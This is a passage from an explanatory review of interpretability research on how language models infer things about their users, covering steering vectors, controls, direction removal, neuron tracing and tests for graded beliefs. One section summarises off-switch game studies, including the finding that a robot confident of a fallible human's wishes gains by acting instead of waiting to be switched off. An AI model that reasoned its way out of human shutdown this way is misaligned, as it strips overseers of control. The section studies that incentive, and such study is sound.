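Here v is a direction, such as a probe's weights scaled to length 1, and N is the strength of the push. Researchers can also take a direction out:

h′ = h − α(v·h)v

The number v·h measures how far h extends along v. With α = 1, the edit removes that component exactly. With α = 2, it reverses the component's sign, and with α = 5, it reverses the sign and makes the component four times as large.

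The probe's output can't show whether the model uses what the probe reads. The example probe in the first section had weights (1.5, −1) and gave a probability of 0.82 at h = (2, 1). Its weight vector has length 1.80, so moving h one unit in that direction raises the score from 1.5 to 3.3 and the probability to 0.96. This increase follows from the probe's arithmetic and would occur even if the model didn't use that direction at all.

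### Controls

A large enough push in any direction can change a reply, so the first control is a random vector of the same length. In a space with 5,120 dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to v (the cosine is typically about 0.014), so it disturbs the model while barely changing the attribute. One or two random vectors aren't enough. In Kwon's experiment on unwanted feedback, the best of 48 random vectors came within one reply of the learned vector. Removing a direction requires extra care because the size of the edit depends on the hidden state's component along that direction. This component is usually small for a random direction, so researchers have to match the size of the change as well as the length of the direction.

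The model may be insensitive to most random directions, so a probe's vector can easily have a larger effect than a random one. Comparing it with a vector for an unrelated attribute is a harder test. If the education vector makes outfit suggestions as feminine as the gender vector does, the effect has little to do with gender.

Researchers should also check for spill-over, where a gender vector changes answers that depend on income or age. Steering one attribute through Holmov and colleagues' compressed vector often changed the model's beliefs about other attributes. Chen and colleagues list the assumption that attributes are independent as a limitation of their steering.

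Finally, the replies have to stay fluent and competent, even when the researcher only wants to know whether they changed. If a strong push leaves the model able to write only short, simple sentences, a judge may mistake this damage for a sign that the model now takes the user to be less educated.

### The 2024 steering test

Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions for each of their four user attributes, choosing ones whose answers might depend on that attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They had LLaMa2Chat-13B answer each question twice, pushing its hidden states towards one category for one answer and the opposite category for the other: older adult or adolescent, female or male, college or some schooling, high or low socioeconomic status. GPT-4 judged which reply fitted which user.

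The researchers applied a push of strength 8 at each of ten layers, the 20th to the 29th, and repeated it until the reply was complete. They had picked these settings on a few questions outside the test set, which avoids tuning the vector to the test questions. They ran the test with both sets of probes described earlier, using pushes of the same length.

| Attribute | Success, end-of-message probe | Success, appended-sentence probe |
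|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Gender | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Education | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The end-of-message probes steered better on every attribute, although they were slightly less accurate at reading them. The gap on any single attribute is too small to be convincing, at most four questions out of 30, but across all 120 questions these probes steered successfully on 117, compared with 105 for the other probes.

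Chen and colleagues suggest that the end-of-message probes steer better because they learned from hidden states in which the model was about to handle many kinds of requests. The other probes learned from states in which the model was about to name an attribute. That seems plausible, since information about whether the next word is "male" or "female" does little to help the model recommend a restaurant. In any case, researchers can't assume that the most accurate probe gives the best steering vector.

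The Hawaii answers come from one of the socioeconomic questions. They are more informative than a success in the forced choice because they include the ordinary reply as well as the steered one, and a specific factual claim changed between the two. But this is a single example, and steering strongly in some other direction might also produce false claims about flights.

### What a choice between two opposed replies can show

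GPT-4 would get about 15 of 30 questions right by guessing, so even the lowest score, 24, is well above chance. The replies therefore differ in the expected direction, and a reader can connect the difference with the attribute.

The difference GPT-4 detects between the replies needn't be in the advice. In the published examples, the reply for an adolescent who wants outdoor activities opens with "Hey there!" and suggests rock climbing, while the one for an older adult suggests bird watching and croquet. GPT-4 could have sorted this pair by the greeting alone. Its choice also doesn't show how large the difference is, or whether both replies differ from the one the model would ordinarily give, so a single intervention may have produced the whole difference.

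GPT-4's task was to match replies to levels of education, so the test also does not show whether steering changed other attributes of the user model. When asked about supply and demand, the model steered towards "some schooling" talks about toys and adds emojis, while the model steered towards college writes "ceteris paribus". The first reply reads as if the user were a small child, though many adults have little schooling. The education vector may therefore have changed the user's apparent age too.

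The 30 questions also share one vector per category at each layer, so they aren't 30 independent tests of that vector. A random vector might happen to make replies more formal in one direction and more casual in the other. GPT-4 might then assign the formal reply to the older adult nearly every time, and the random vector would score close to 1.00 (or close to 0 if its sign were reversed). The right comparison is therefore with the scores of many random vectors, not with 0.5. In their test, Chen and colleagues compared their two kinds of probe with each other and included no random vectors.

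### Removing the signal of one cue

Adding a vector of fixed size to the hidden state also doesn't show how the model behaves in ordinary conversations, where nobody adds one. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that inferred demographics affect models' career and activity recommendations, even though commercial models refuse to reason from a stated gender when asked to. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, change the user's text and trace the effect through the hidden state to the reply.

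The researchers had GPT-4o write 50 scenarios, each with matched five-turn conversations. In one version, every user message contains a cue to the user's race, gender or age, such as a food, a hobby or a mention of Kwanzaa, without naming the group. In the neutral version, fillers replace the cues. Every conversation ends with the same request for five movie recommendations. The researchers measured how much the plots of the recommended movies differed between versions, and what share of the movies GPT-4o classified as associated with the group. A human annotator agreed with GPT-4o's classifications 80% of the time.

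The recommendations shifted significantly in 31 of the 45 combinations of nine kinds of cue and five models, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters. Cues that the user was Black or that the user was a child had an effect in all five models, while cues that the user was white had no effect in any of them.

Yan and colleagues then subtracted the neutral version's hidden state from the cued version's at the last token, in layers they had found to carry the cue's effect. The recommendations tended to change more when this difference vector was longer. For cues that the user was Black, the correlation between the vector's length and the change in the recommended movies' plots ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 across models. The highest correlation for any cue was 0.87. The correlation was weak where the recommendations hardly changed. It doesn't establish alone that the model uses this difference to choose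 movies, because more striking cues would change both the hidden state and the recommendations.

The removal experiment tests more directly whether the model uses what the probe reads. It used three of the models and conversations with two kinds of cue, such as race and age. For each kind, the researchers averaged the difference vectors, took out the part that pointed along the other kind's average, and removed the resulting direction while the model wrote its reply. In Qwen3-8B, removing the race direction lowered the share of race-associated movies by 0.128 (about two-thirds of a movie in a list of five) when the other cues concerned age and by 0.092 when they concerned gender. Removing a random direction of matched size changed the share by 0.001.

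Those figures are for α = 5, which reverses the component and makes it four times as large. They therefore show the effect of pushing the model away from the cue rather than of removing the cue's signal. The effect grew steadily with α, so exact removal (α = 1) had a smaller effect. The models mostly kept their general abilities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy stayed within 0.6 percentage points of normal at α = 1 and fell by at most 2.8 at α = 5.

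Removal did worse in the check for spill-over, which covered 18 settings (three models, three pairings of cues and two targets per pairing). It significantly reduced the share of the targeted kind of movie in seven settings, and it did so without affecting the other kind in only three. The clearest success was in Mistral-7B, where removing the gender direction lowered the share of gender-associated movies by 0.169 and changed the share of race-associated ones by 0.004. In Qwen3-8B, an attempt to remove race from conversations with race and age cues lowered the share of race-associated movies by 0.130 and the share of age-associated ones by 0.104. These results use whichever removal strength worked best on the target, so they somewhat overstate how well removal works.

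Yan and colleagues also report that removal had up to 9.2 times the effect of an instruction to ignore demographics. That figure comes from the Qwen3-8B target on which removal had the least effect. Removal shifted the plot-based measure by 0.055, compared with 0.006 for the instruction. This measure moved away from both kinds of cue whichever one the researchers removed, so some of the advantage may be general drift in the recommendations.

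The multi-cue conversations explain part of the difficulty. In hidden states, the difference vector for two kinds of cue together was roughly a weighted sum of the vectors for each kind alone, with average weights of 0.84 and 0.80 for race and gender in Llama-3-8B. But the shift in the recommendations was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the separate shifts. This is unsurprising for a list with only five places, but it means removing one cue may let another have more effect.

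The largest doubt is about what the direction represents. A user who mentions Kwanzaa may get movies about Black families because the model has inferred the user's race, or because the movies continue the topic. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these explanations, and they don't claim that the model infers an identity first. Their experiment is evidence that the model uses a signal the cues create, which may or may not be part of a user model. In *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection to studies that treat one cue, such as a name or a dialect, as interchangeable with other signs of the same group. Intervening on a direction averaged over foods and hobbies may not change the influence of a name.

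### An accurate arrangement that barely moves the answers

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) separates three properties that can be mistaken for one another when a probe succeeds. Information about a group is readable if a probe can recover it, faithful if the model's arrangement of groups matches their real differences, and used if it affects the model's answers. The study covers survey groups named in the prompt, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29, rather than users whose traits the model has to infer, but the distinction applies equally to user models.

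To measure faithfulness, Robbani took 169 groups of respondents from Pew Research Center surveys and computed how far apart each pair's real answers were. He then computed the distances between the groups' internal representations in Mistral-7B and correlated the two sets of distances. In one attention head out of 1,024, in layer 11, the distances correlated significantly with the survey distances for all six types of group. The correlation reached 0.63 for groups defined by age and party, after correction for picking the best location.

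Replacing the whole identity in the prompt barely moved the predicted answers towards the new group's real ones. The shift was about 0.004, when the total error was about 0.37. Robbani then tried patching, which copies part of the internal state from a run with one identity into a run with another. He replaced the output of all 32 heads in layer 11 at the token that names the identity.

| Groups defined by | Match with survey (correlation) | Shift from replacing the identity in the prompt | p-value for patching layer 11 |
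|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.63 | 0.0165 | 0.022 |
| Education and income | 0.58 | 0.0194 | 0.23 |
| Religion and party | 0.52 | 0.0020 | 0.15 |
| Race and party | 0.52 | 0.0032 | 0.11 |
| Race and ideology | 0.30 | 0.0176 | 0.0020 |
| Race and religion | 0.21 | 0.0026 | 0.27 |

Of the six types, only race and ideology passes the significance threshold of 0.0042 that Robbani set to allow for 12 tests, and its match with the survey is among the weakest. For that type, patching recovered 42% of the shift that replacing the identity produced. Six types are too few to rule out a modest link between how well a type's arrangement matches the survey and whether the model uses it, but a good match doesn't guarantee that patching will have a detectable effect.

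Robbani's p-values are cautious because they are based on the number of pairs of groups, not the number of test items. Each type had 240 items, but these came from only 12 pairs, and items from the same pair tend to succeed or fail together. Counting items would have made layer 1 look like a clear success for race and religion, with a p-value of 0.0005 even after allowing for the choice among 32 layers. The same reason for caution applies to Chen and colleagues' questions.

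Replacing the identity changed the answers more for education and income than for any other type, so the model does use that information. But patching a single layer never had a convincing effect. The most likely reason is that several layers carry the identity, so changing one leaves the old value in the others. Robbani gives this kind of redundancy as an alternative explanation for his null results.

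Patching only the most faithful head never produced a significant shift in the right direction. For race and religion, it moved answers the wrong way in all 12 pairs. In the 2024 test, too, intervening where the probe read best worked poorly.

### Tracing individual neurons

Steering tests one direction that the researcher chose in advance. Arora, Wu and colleagues (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026) instead work backwards from the output to find the neurons that contributed to it. Each neuron is a single number that a layer calculates while computing its update to the residual stream.

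For a given prompt, the researchers replace the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations that hold near that prompt. This lets them estimate each neuron's contribution to the scores of the most likely next words in one backward pass, and they keep the neurons that account for at least 0.5% of the total. Because the estimates rely on an approximation, they check them in the original model by multiplying the neurons' values by some factor and watching the output.

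In one example, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their trace found 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 and sorted them into six groups by meaning. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states, as expected if those neurons carry the intermediate step. Suppressing the "state" group didn't change the top answer. Across 50 such questions, scaling a single neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

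Arora and colleagues also apply the method to user modeling, which earlier work of this kind had not studied. To find the neurons behind a labeled property, they use the AUC to measure how well each neuron's estimated contribution separates examples with the label from examples without it. A probe would instead measure how well the hidden state separates them. In the flight advice example at the start of this section, a probe would detect gender in a neuron that encodes it but contributes nothing to the advice, while the trace would exclude that neuron.

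Their work on addition includes a version of the unrelated-attribute control. For sums of two numbers below 100, they found neurons that tracked each possible last digit, all with an AUC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. They also searched for neurons that tracked the remainder after division by a number such as 3 or 7. These remainders should play no part in decimal addition, and the AUCs stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. A trace of user inferences could include the same check, with attributes that shouldn't matter to the request.

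### What a positive or negative result licenses

If adding a direction to the model's hidden states changes the replies as expected, and adding random or unrelated vectors doesn't, then the model's later layers respond to that direction for the requests tested. The direction may still have no such effect in ordinary conversations, where the differences between users may be far smaller than the added vector. Researchers can check this by measuring how much users' hidden states differ along the direction and adding a vector of that size.

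Removing a direction supports a stronger conclusion than pushing along it. If a cue in the user's text shifts the reply, and removing the direction at α = 1 undoes much of the shift, the model was relying on that direction in that conversation. The direction may still represent the topic rather than the user, unless the test includes conversations where the usual link between the two doesn't hold. A reply that changes smoothly as the researcher pushes harder along the direction isn't evidence of a graded belief, because the researcher varied the strength of the push.

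A negative result alone supports a much weaker conclusion. Researchers should first check whether changing the user's text changes the reply, because a steering vector is unlikely to show that the model uses information if the reply stays the same even when the user states it outright. If the text does matter, the edit may have been too weak or in the wrong place. Kwon's vector had almost no effect at layer 24 of one model but worked every time at layer 28. Other layers may also have held copies of the same information, so researchers should try editing several at once. If the replies still don't change, researchers can reasonably conclude that the model doesn't depend on that direction for those requests, though a gender vector that doesn't affect flight advice may still change advice on what to wear.

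## Telling a graded belief from a single guess

A chat model can act on an inference about its user without representing how likely that inference is to be right. The steering experiments above can't rule this out, because most of them push the model from one value to another, such as from "male" to "female". A graded belief becomes useful when the model has an alternative to acting on its best guess, such as asking the user.

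Suppose a user shares a birdhouse and the model has to choose between praise and criticism. The right response scores 1 and the wrong one −1. The model can also ask what the user wants, which subtracts 0.1 but lets it respond correctly afterwards, for a score of 0.90. If its best guess is "praise", with probability p, then praising without asking scores p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. That is 0.10 when p is 55%, so the model should ask, and 0.96 when p is 98%, so it should praise straight away. A model that holds only a single guess can't treat the two cases differently, because the guess is "praise" in both.

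How much a model loses by having only a point guess depends on the penalty for asking a question. Suppose the evidence supports 55% confidence for half of the users and 98% for the other half. A model with a graded belief scores 0.93 on average. A model with a point guess scores 0.90 if it always asks and 0.53 if it never does, so it loses only 0.03 by asking everyone. If the penalty is 0.5 instead, the graded belief scores 0.73 and the point guess scores at most 0.53, by never asking.

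### Uncertainty as a reason to defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a similar choice for a robot whose goal is to do what a human wants. The robot doesn't know how much an action is worth to her. It can carry out the action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either let it proceed or switch it off. If she always allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is better whenever the robot believes the action could be either good or bad.

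With the birdhouse payoffs, acting at 55% confidence is worth 0.10, while waiting is worth 0.55 because the human replaces every bad outcome with 0. At 98% confidence, acting is worth 0.96 and waiting 0.98. The incentive to wait falls from 0.45 to 0.02, and it would be zero at full certainty.

The main condition is that the human's decisions reflect her interests. Suppose she decides wrongly one time in ten. Waiting at 55% is then worth 0.45, far better than acting, but at 98% it is worth 0.88, and the robot does better by acting without waiting for her. A robot certain of her wishes has no reason to defer unless she is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that uncertainty is necessary for a robot to leave the switch alone when the human is only partly rational. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that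 too much uncertainty is also a problem, since a robot that always defers isn't much use.

Uncertainty matters here only because the robot can learn from the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent that can't learn more about its objective behaves the same if we replace its uncertainty with an average. A chat model that can't ask questions should therefore praise the birdhouse whether its confidence is 55% or 98%.

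### Why a probe's 70% need not be the model's 70%

A logistic probe's output can look like the model's confidence even when the model holds no uncertainty. Suppose a model always makes a firm guess about the user's gender, is right 70% of the time for men and women alike, and records nothing else about gender. A probe trained on users' true gender does best by giving the guessed gender a probability of 0.70 in every conversation, because that is how often the guess is right.

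A probe is well calibrated if, for example, its label applies to about 70% of the cases it reads as 0.70. Calibration error is the average gap between the readings and the actual shares. Researchers have measured it mostly for probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct, and their results show that readings depend on choices made outside the model. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), correcting a linear probe's outputs after training cut its calibration error from 0.141 to 0.072 without changing the hidden states. A nonlinear probe had a lower error than the linear one in that study, but nonlinear probes had much higher errors than linear ones in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026). Calibration can also fail on a new kind of question. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that a probe's ranking of answers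 carried over to a set of mathematics problems, but its probabilities did not.

A well-calibrated probe reading is not necessarily the model's own confidence. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe on a forecasting model had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the probabilities the model wrote down. The two ranked the forecasts almost equally well. The probe's number is the better guide to whether a forecast will come true, but the model may act on its written probability, or on neither.

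The penalty for large weights also affects the reading, which is why two probes in the earlier example could give readings of 0.55 and 0.88 for the same ambiguous message. Readings from separate one-against-the-rest probes needn't add up to 1, so they may not form a distribution. Dividing each reading by the total makes them add up to 1, but doesn't recover how the model divides its belief among the categories.

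Even a well-calibrated reading of 0.5 is ambiguous. The user may have given signs that point both ways, or no signs at all. Or the user may be in between, for example wanting to hear what is good about the birdhouse but also wanting a tip or two. A clarifying question would help in the first two cases but could waste the user's time in the third, because the model may already represent what they want. A dashboard that shows only the percentage doesn't distinguish these cases.

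Holmov and colleagues train the probe on elicited beliefs, so its target is a distribution that comes from the model. However, the model's multiple-choice answers may not match the belief that shapes its replies.

### Four tests for a graded belief

A *matching test* compares the distribution read from the model with the correct one, for instance by KL divergence. This requires cases where someone can calculate the correct belief, such as a flight task with simulated users. Matching on average isn't enough if most cases are easy, because when the correct belief is 0.98, a single guess treated as 1.00 is off by only 0.02.

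An *entropy test* therefore uses states that have the same best guess but warrant different levels of certainty, such as (0.9, 0.1) and (0.55, 0.45). Entropy can't replace the matching test, though, because (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have the same entropy but opposite best guesses.

An *updating test* adds evidence and checks whether the model's belief changes as Bayes' rule requires. The rule multiplies the odds by how much more likely the evidence is under one possibility than under the other. Suppose a remark is three times as likely from someone who wants praise as from someone who wants criticism. An unsure model that gives a probability of 0.55 that the user wants praise should rise to 0.79 after the remark (odds of 1.22 to 1 become 3.67 to 1). A confident model that starts at 0.90 should rise only to 0.96.

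In an *editing test*, researchers change the uncertainty in the model's hidden state, keep the best guess fixed, and watch how the model behaves. If they lower its belief that the user wants praise from 0.98 to 0.55, a model that uses its uncertainty should ask what the user wants more often, or at least give less probability to openings that assume the answer is praise.

### Small transformers that hold whole distributions

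The first clear evidence that a transformer can hold a graded belief comes from models trained on artificial sequences. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) generated the sequences with hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each step. An observer who knows the process but sees only the tokens can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each hidden state.

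One of their examples is a process that repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who joins at an unknown point gives each of the three positions in the cycle a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is 0. It was either the fixed 0, in which case a 1 comes next, or the random bit, in which case the fixed 0 comes next. The fixed 0 was certain to appear at its position, while the random bit had only a 50% chance of being 0, so the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. If the next token is 1, the first token must have been the fixed 0, and the observer is certain that a random bit follows.

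The next token has a 50% chance of being 0 both at the start, when the observer knows nothing about the position, and after "01", when the observer is sure of it. The probe reading of 0.5 is ambiguous in the same way. A model that kept only its next-token prediction would lose the distinction between these two states.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences from a process with three hidden states and three tokens, without telling it about the states. They then fitted a linear regression from the transformer's 64-number activations to the correct probabilities of the three states. The correct probabilities form a fractal when plotted in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty, and the regression recovered the same pattern from the activations. It also worked when they fitted it on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the probabilities among the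 sequences, the predicted points collapsed to the center of the triangle, so the regression wasn't imposing the shape itself.

A second process emits two random bits and then a third that indicates whether they differ. It has 36 distinct belief states, many of which lead to the same next-token prediction. The distances between the model's representations of these states matched the distances between the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched the distances between next-token predictions with an R² of 0.31. The regression recovered these beliefs only when it received all the layers together, so a probe on one layer could miss a graded belief that the model holds.

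These results pass the matching and entropy tests for small models. The readings also follow the correct belief from token to token, but Shai and colleagues didn't test how the model updates it or edit the model's activations. The processes had at most five hidden states and three tokens. The researchers suggest a link to users, though they didn't test it, since a model trained on text by many people would have to infer which kind of user is writing and what state that user is in.

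*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) examines belief updating through the models' outputs. In one task, each sequence reveals a new random pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs, one pair at a time. The outputs not yet seen are equally likely for the next input, so the correct entropy falls from 4.32 bits at the start to 1 bit when two are left. A small transformer's predictions differed from the correct distribution by a KL divergence of about 0.001 bits. It can't have memorized the answers, because there are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible pairings and it trained on 100,000 sequences.

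### The same signs in language models

Those transformers were trained for the tasks they were tested on. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for belief states in six ordinary language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They prompted the models with 20,000 letters generated by a hidden Markov model and fitted linear probes to the models' hidden states from the last quarter of the sequence. Across 40 such processes, the best probes reached an R² of 0.83 to 0.99. For two of the four families of processes, the models' hidden states clearly held more information about the belief than next-token predictions could explain.

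Balcells and colleagues selected processes that the models could predict well, and the predictions took 5,000 to 10,000 tokens to settle. Few users write that much before they expect a useful reply. But a chat model has already seen a lot of human-written text in training, so it doesn't have to learn from scratch how users behave.

Language models can also become less certain when the evidence changes. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B a thousand numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, then switched the mean to 700 and kept the standard deviation the same. The model's predictions soon centered on the new mean, but they became more spread out than the numbers themselves and took about 300 more numbers to narrow again. A model that held one value for the mean and one for the spread, and changed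 only the mean, would not produce this extra spread. It is a sign of uncertainty about which distribution the numbers now come from.

The evidence is weaker in natural-looking text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026), a language model wrote ordinary prose while a hidden variable with eight values steered its word choice. A small transformer was trained on text in which the variable could move only between neighboring values, and a probe recovered the correct belief about the variable from this model with an R² of 0.49. A probe on a second transformer, trained on text in which the variable jumped freely among all eight values, still reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of what the probe recovered from the first model therefore didn't depend on that model having learned how the variable moves, although tracking the variable's current value was useful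 for the second model too.

### Could the probe be calculating the belief?

All of these probe results are open to the objection that the probe may have calculated the belief itself from simpler information in the model's hidden state. Suppose a model has seen three clues that the user wants A and one that the user wants B. If A and B were equally likely at first and each clue doubles the odds for its side, the odds are 2 × 2 × 2 to 2, or 4 to 1, so the correct belief in A is 80%. But the hidden state might contain only the two counts, 3 and 1. A logistic probe can multiply the first count by ln 2 and the second by −ln 2, which gives a score of 0.693 × (3 − 1) = 1.386. The sigmoid turns this score into 0.80, the correct belief, although the model has only counted clues.

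Such a probe would pass the matching test. It would also pass the entropy test, because it outputs 94% when five clues point one way and one points the other, and the updating test, because each further clue doubles the odds. More data of the same kind therefore can't answer the objection.

Linear regression has no sigmoid, so it can't calculate the 80% exactly from the counts, but this is a weak safeguard against mistaking counts for a belief. If the difference between the counts ranges from −3 to 3 and every value is equally common, a straight line fitted to the correct beliefs has an R² of 0.99. The fractal that Shai and colleagues found is a better safeguard, because the hidden states of their process change over time, and simple counts would not reproduce the fractal's details.

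This worry has some experimental support. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) analyzed a one-layer transformer trained on the same kind of process. Its attention mechanism first adds up a separate correction for each earlier token, with less weight on tokens further back. Partway through the layer, this running tally forms a different fractal from the correct beliefs. The second half of the layer then converts it into something that closely matches them. Balcells and colleagues also found that their probes recovered a surprising amount of the belief from sequences with no long-range structure to track, and they accept that the belief might be readable from other features that the model represents.

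A model that stores counts may still have a graded belief, because the 80% can be calculated from them. If later layers do this calculation and the reply depends on the result, the model has a graded belief for any practical purpose, including deciding when to ask. The objection is serious only if the later layers just check which count is larger.

The editing test can distinguish these cases. Researchers could change the hidden state from three clues against one to two against one. The best guess is still A, but the correct belief falls from 80% to 67%. A model that uses its uncertainty should become more cautious, while one that only checks which count is larger should behave the same. Changing the state to six clues against four is a control, because the correct belief is still 80% and the behavior shouldn't change.

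### Editing a belief and nothing else

Experiments on artificial sequences come close to this test. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences produced by two interacting random processes. The residual stream represented the belief about each process in a separate subspace, so the researchers could replace one belief without changing the other. In their main example, this closed about 98% of the gap between the unedited prediction and the correct prediction for the new belief. Mixing the old and new beliefs gave intermediate predictions. As with steering, a smooth response isn't enough to show a graded belief. The intermediate predictions would also have to match Bayes' rule. The method failed on some processes.

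Balcells and colleagues got a similar result in language models. Inserting a target belief at the last ten tokens, in the final third of the layers, moved the model's predictions towards those the belief implies, while inserting a random belief did not. But each belief determines a next-token prediction, so the edit may have worked by changing only that prediction. The researchers could change the rest of the belief separately and detect the change in later layers, but whether it affects anything the model predicts after the next token is unresolved.

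Editing the uncertainty alone is also hard. When Sarfati and colleagues pushed hidden states in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700, the predictions became much too spread out along the way. The hidden states for different means lie along a curve, and the straight line leaves it. Following the curve kept the spread closer to normal. Similarly, an edit meant to make a model less sure that someone wants praise could change its estimate of what they want. It could also make the model hesitant about everything, so a useful control is to edit its uncertainty about something irrelevant, such as the user's age, and check that it doesn't ask more questions about the birdhouse.

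The editing test has to be run on the finished chat model, because later training can change whether a model uses a belief it still holds. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, trained small transformers to predict sequences with two hidden variables, then trained them further on decisions where only one variable affected the reward. When the further training used example decisions, the part of the belief about the other variable that helps predict the next token was still 98% as readable as before. The models still used that variable to predict tokens, but their decisions were 15% as sensitive to it as before. Reinforcement learning that penalized departures from the original model kept the decisions sensitive to it.

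A chat model could similarly have a graded belief about what its user wants but be trained to answer without asking clarifying questions. If editing its uncertainty then doesn't change how often it asks them, researchers should also check its next-word probabilities before concluding that it has only a single guess.

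## Measuring graded beliefs when the correct belief is known

Nobody can calculate exactly how likely someone who shares a birdhouse is to want praise, so researchers have no correct belief to compare with the model's. They can calculate the correct belief when the users are simulated and choose by a fixed rule. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had language models recommend flights to such users, and a later study looked inside some of the same models.

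### The flight task

In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights based on their departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user then says which flight they prefer, but not why.

Each user has a hidden weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of the four features. A weight of −1 for price means a strong preference for cheap flights, and 0 means that price doesn't matter. Each feature of a flight has a value from 0 to 1. The user multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results and picks the flight with the highest total. There are 625 possible combinations of weights, or 624 without the user who is indifferent to everything.

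The correct belief starts with the same probability for every possible user. Ties aside, each user would make a given choice with probability 1 or 0. Bayes' rule therefore eliminates the users who would have chosen differently and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

A smaller version shows one update. Suppose flights differ only in price and duration, only four kinds of user exist, and the user picks flight A. The table gives each flight's price and duration in brackets, and the total each kind of user would give it.

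| Weights for price and duration | Flight A (0.2, 0.6) | Flight B (0.5, 0.4) | Flight C (0.9, 0.1) | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 0 | −0.20 | −0.50 | −0.90 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| −1 and −1 | −0.80 | −0.90 | −1.00 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| −0.5 and −1 | −0.70 | −0.65 | −0.55 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 0 and −1 | −0.60 | −0.40 | −0.10 | 1/4 | 0 |

The last two users would have picked C, so the choice rules them out and the entropy falls from 2 bits to 1. The weight for price is now certainly −1, and the weight for duration is equally likely to be 0 or −1.

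Qiu and colleagues wrote a program, the Bayesian assistant, that calculates these beliefs exactly. To make a recommendation, it averages the weights that are still possible, which gives −1 and −0.5 here. Suppose the best flights in the next round are D (0.3, 0.9) and E (0.5, 0.3). Their totals are −0.75 and −0.65, so the assistant recommends E. If the user picks E, only the second user in the table remains possible.

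An assistant with a point guess of −1 and −0.5 for the weights would also recommend E, but the user's agreement would not change its guess. Suppose the round after that offers G (0.2, 0.8) and H (0.6, 0.3). Under the point guess, G scores −0.60 and H scores −0.75, so that assistant favors G. The Bayesian assistant now puts all its probability on a duration weight of −1, which gives G a score of −1.00 and H a score of −0.90, so it favors H.

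A single recommendation can't show whether a model holds a graded belief about the user. Each total is a weighted sum, so any two beliefs with the same average weights lead to the same recommendation, however much they differ in certainty. That difference can appear only after another choice.

### Training on educated guesses

The Bayesian assistant predicted users' choices on new sets of flights 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Guessing would give 33%. Untuned language models did much worse. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, scored 37% after both the first and fifth rounds. The best of the eight models, Llama 3 70B, reached 58% after the fifth. People who took the assistant's place for 48 of the simulated users reached 47%.

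Qiu and colleagues then tuned two versions of each of three open models, using 6,240 five-round conversations per version. One version learned to copy the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including its early mistakes, and the other learned to recommend the flight the user preferred. Gemma's final score rose to 76% after training on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, compared with 61% after training on the user's preferred flights.

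A model learns better from the assistant's guesses than from the user's true choices, probably because a guess always follows from the conversation so far, while a true choice also depends on weights the user hasn't revealed yet. A model trained on true choices therefore has to learn from many answers it could not have worked out.

The gains carried over to other tasks. The Gemma model that learned from the Bayesian assistant scored 66% on hotel recommendations and 73% on real products from a web shop, compared with 37% and 54% for the untuned model. Every system, including the Bayesian assistant, did worse with 500 human users, because people's choices didn't always fit the preferences they had stated.

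In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, a summary for Google Research, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) write that language models need to estimate how likely their internal representations are to be accurate. Better recommendations don't show that the tuned models do this, so checking requires looking at their hidden states.

### Agreement and output uncertainty

In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) did this for three versions of Gemma 2 9B: the starting model, a "Bayes-tuned" version trained on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, and a "choice-tuned" version trained on users' true choices. The two tuned versions differ only in the answers used to train them.

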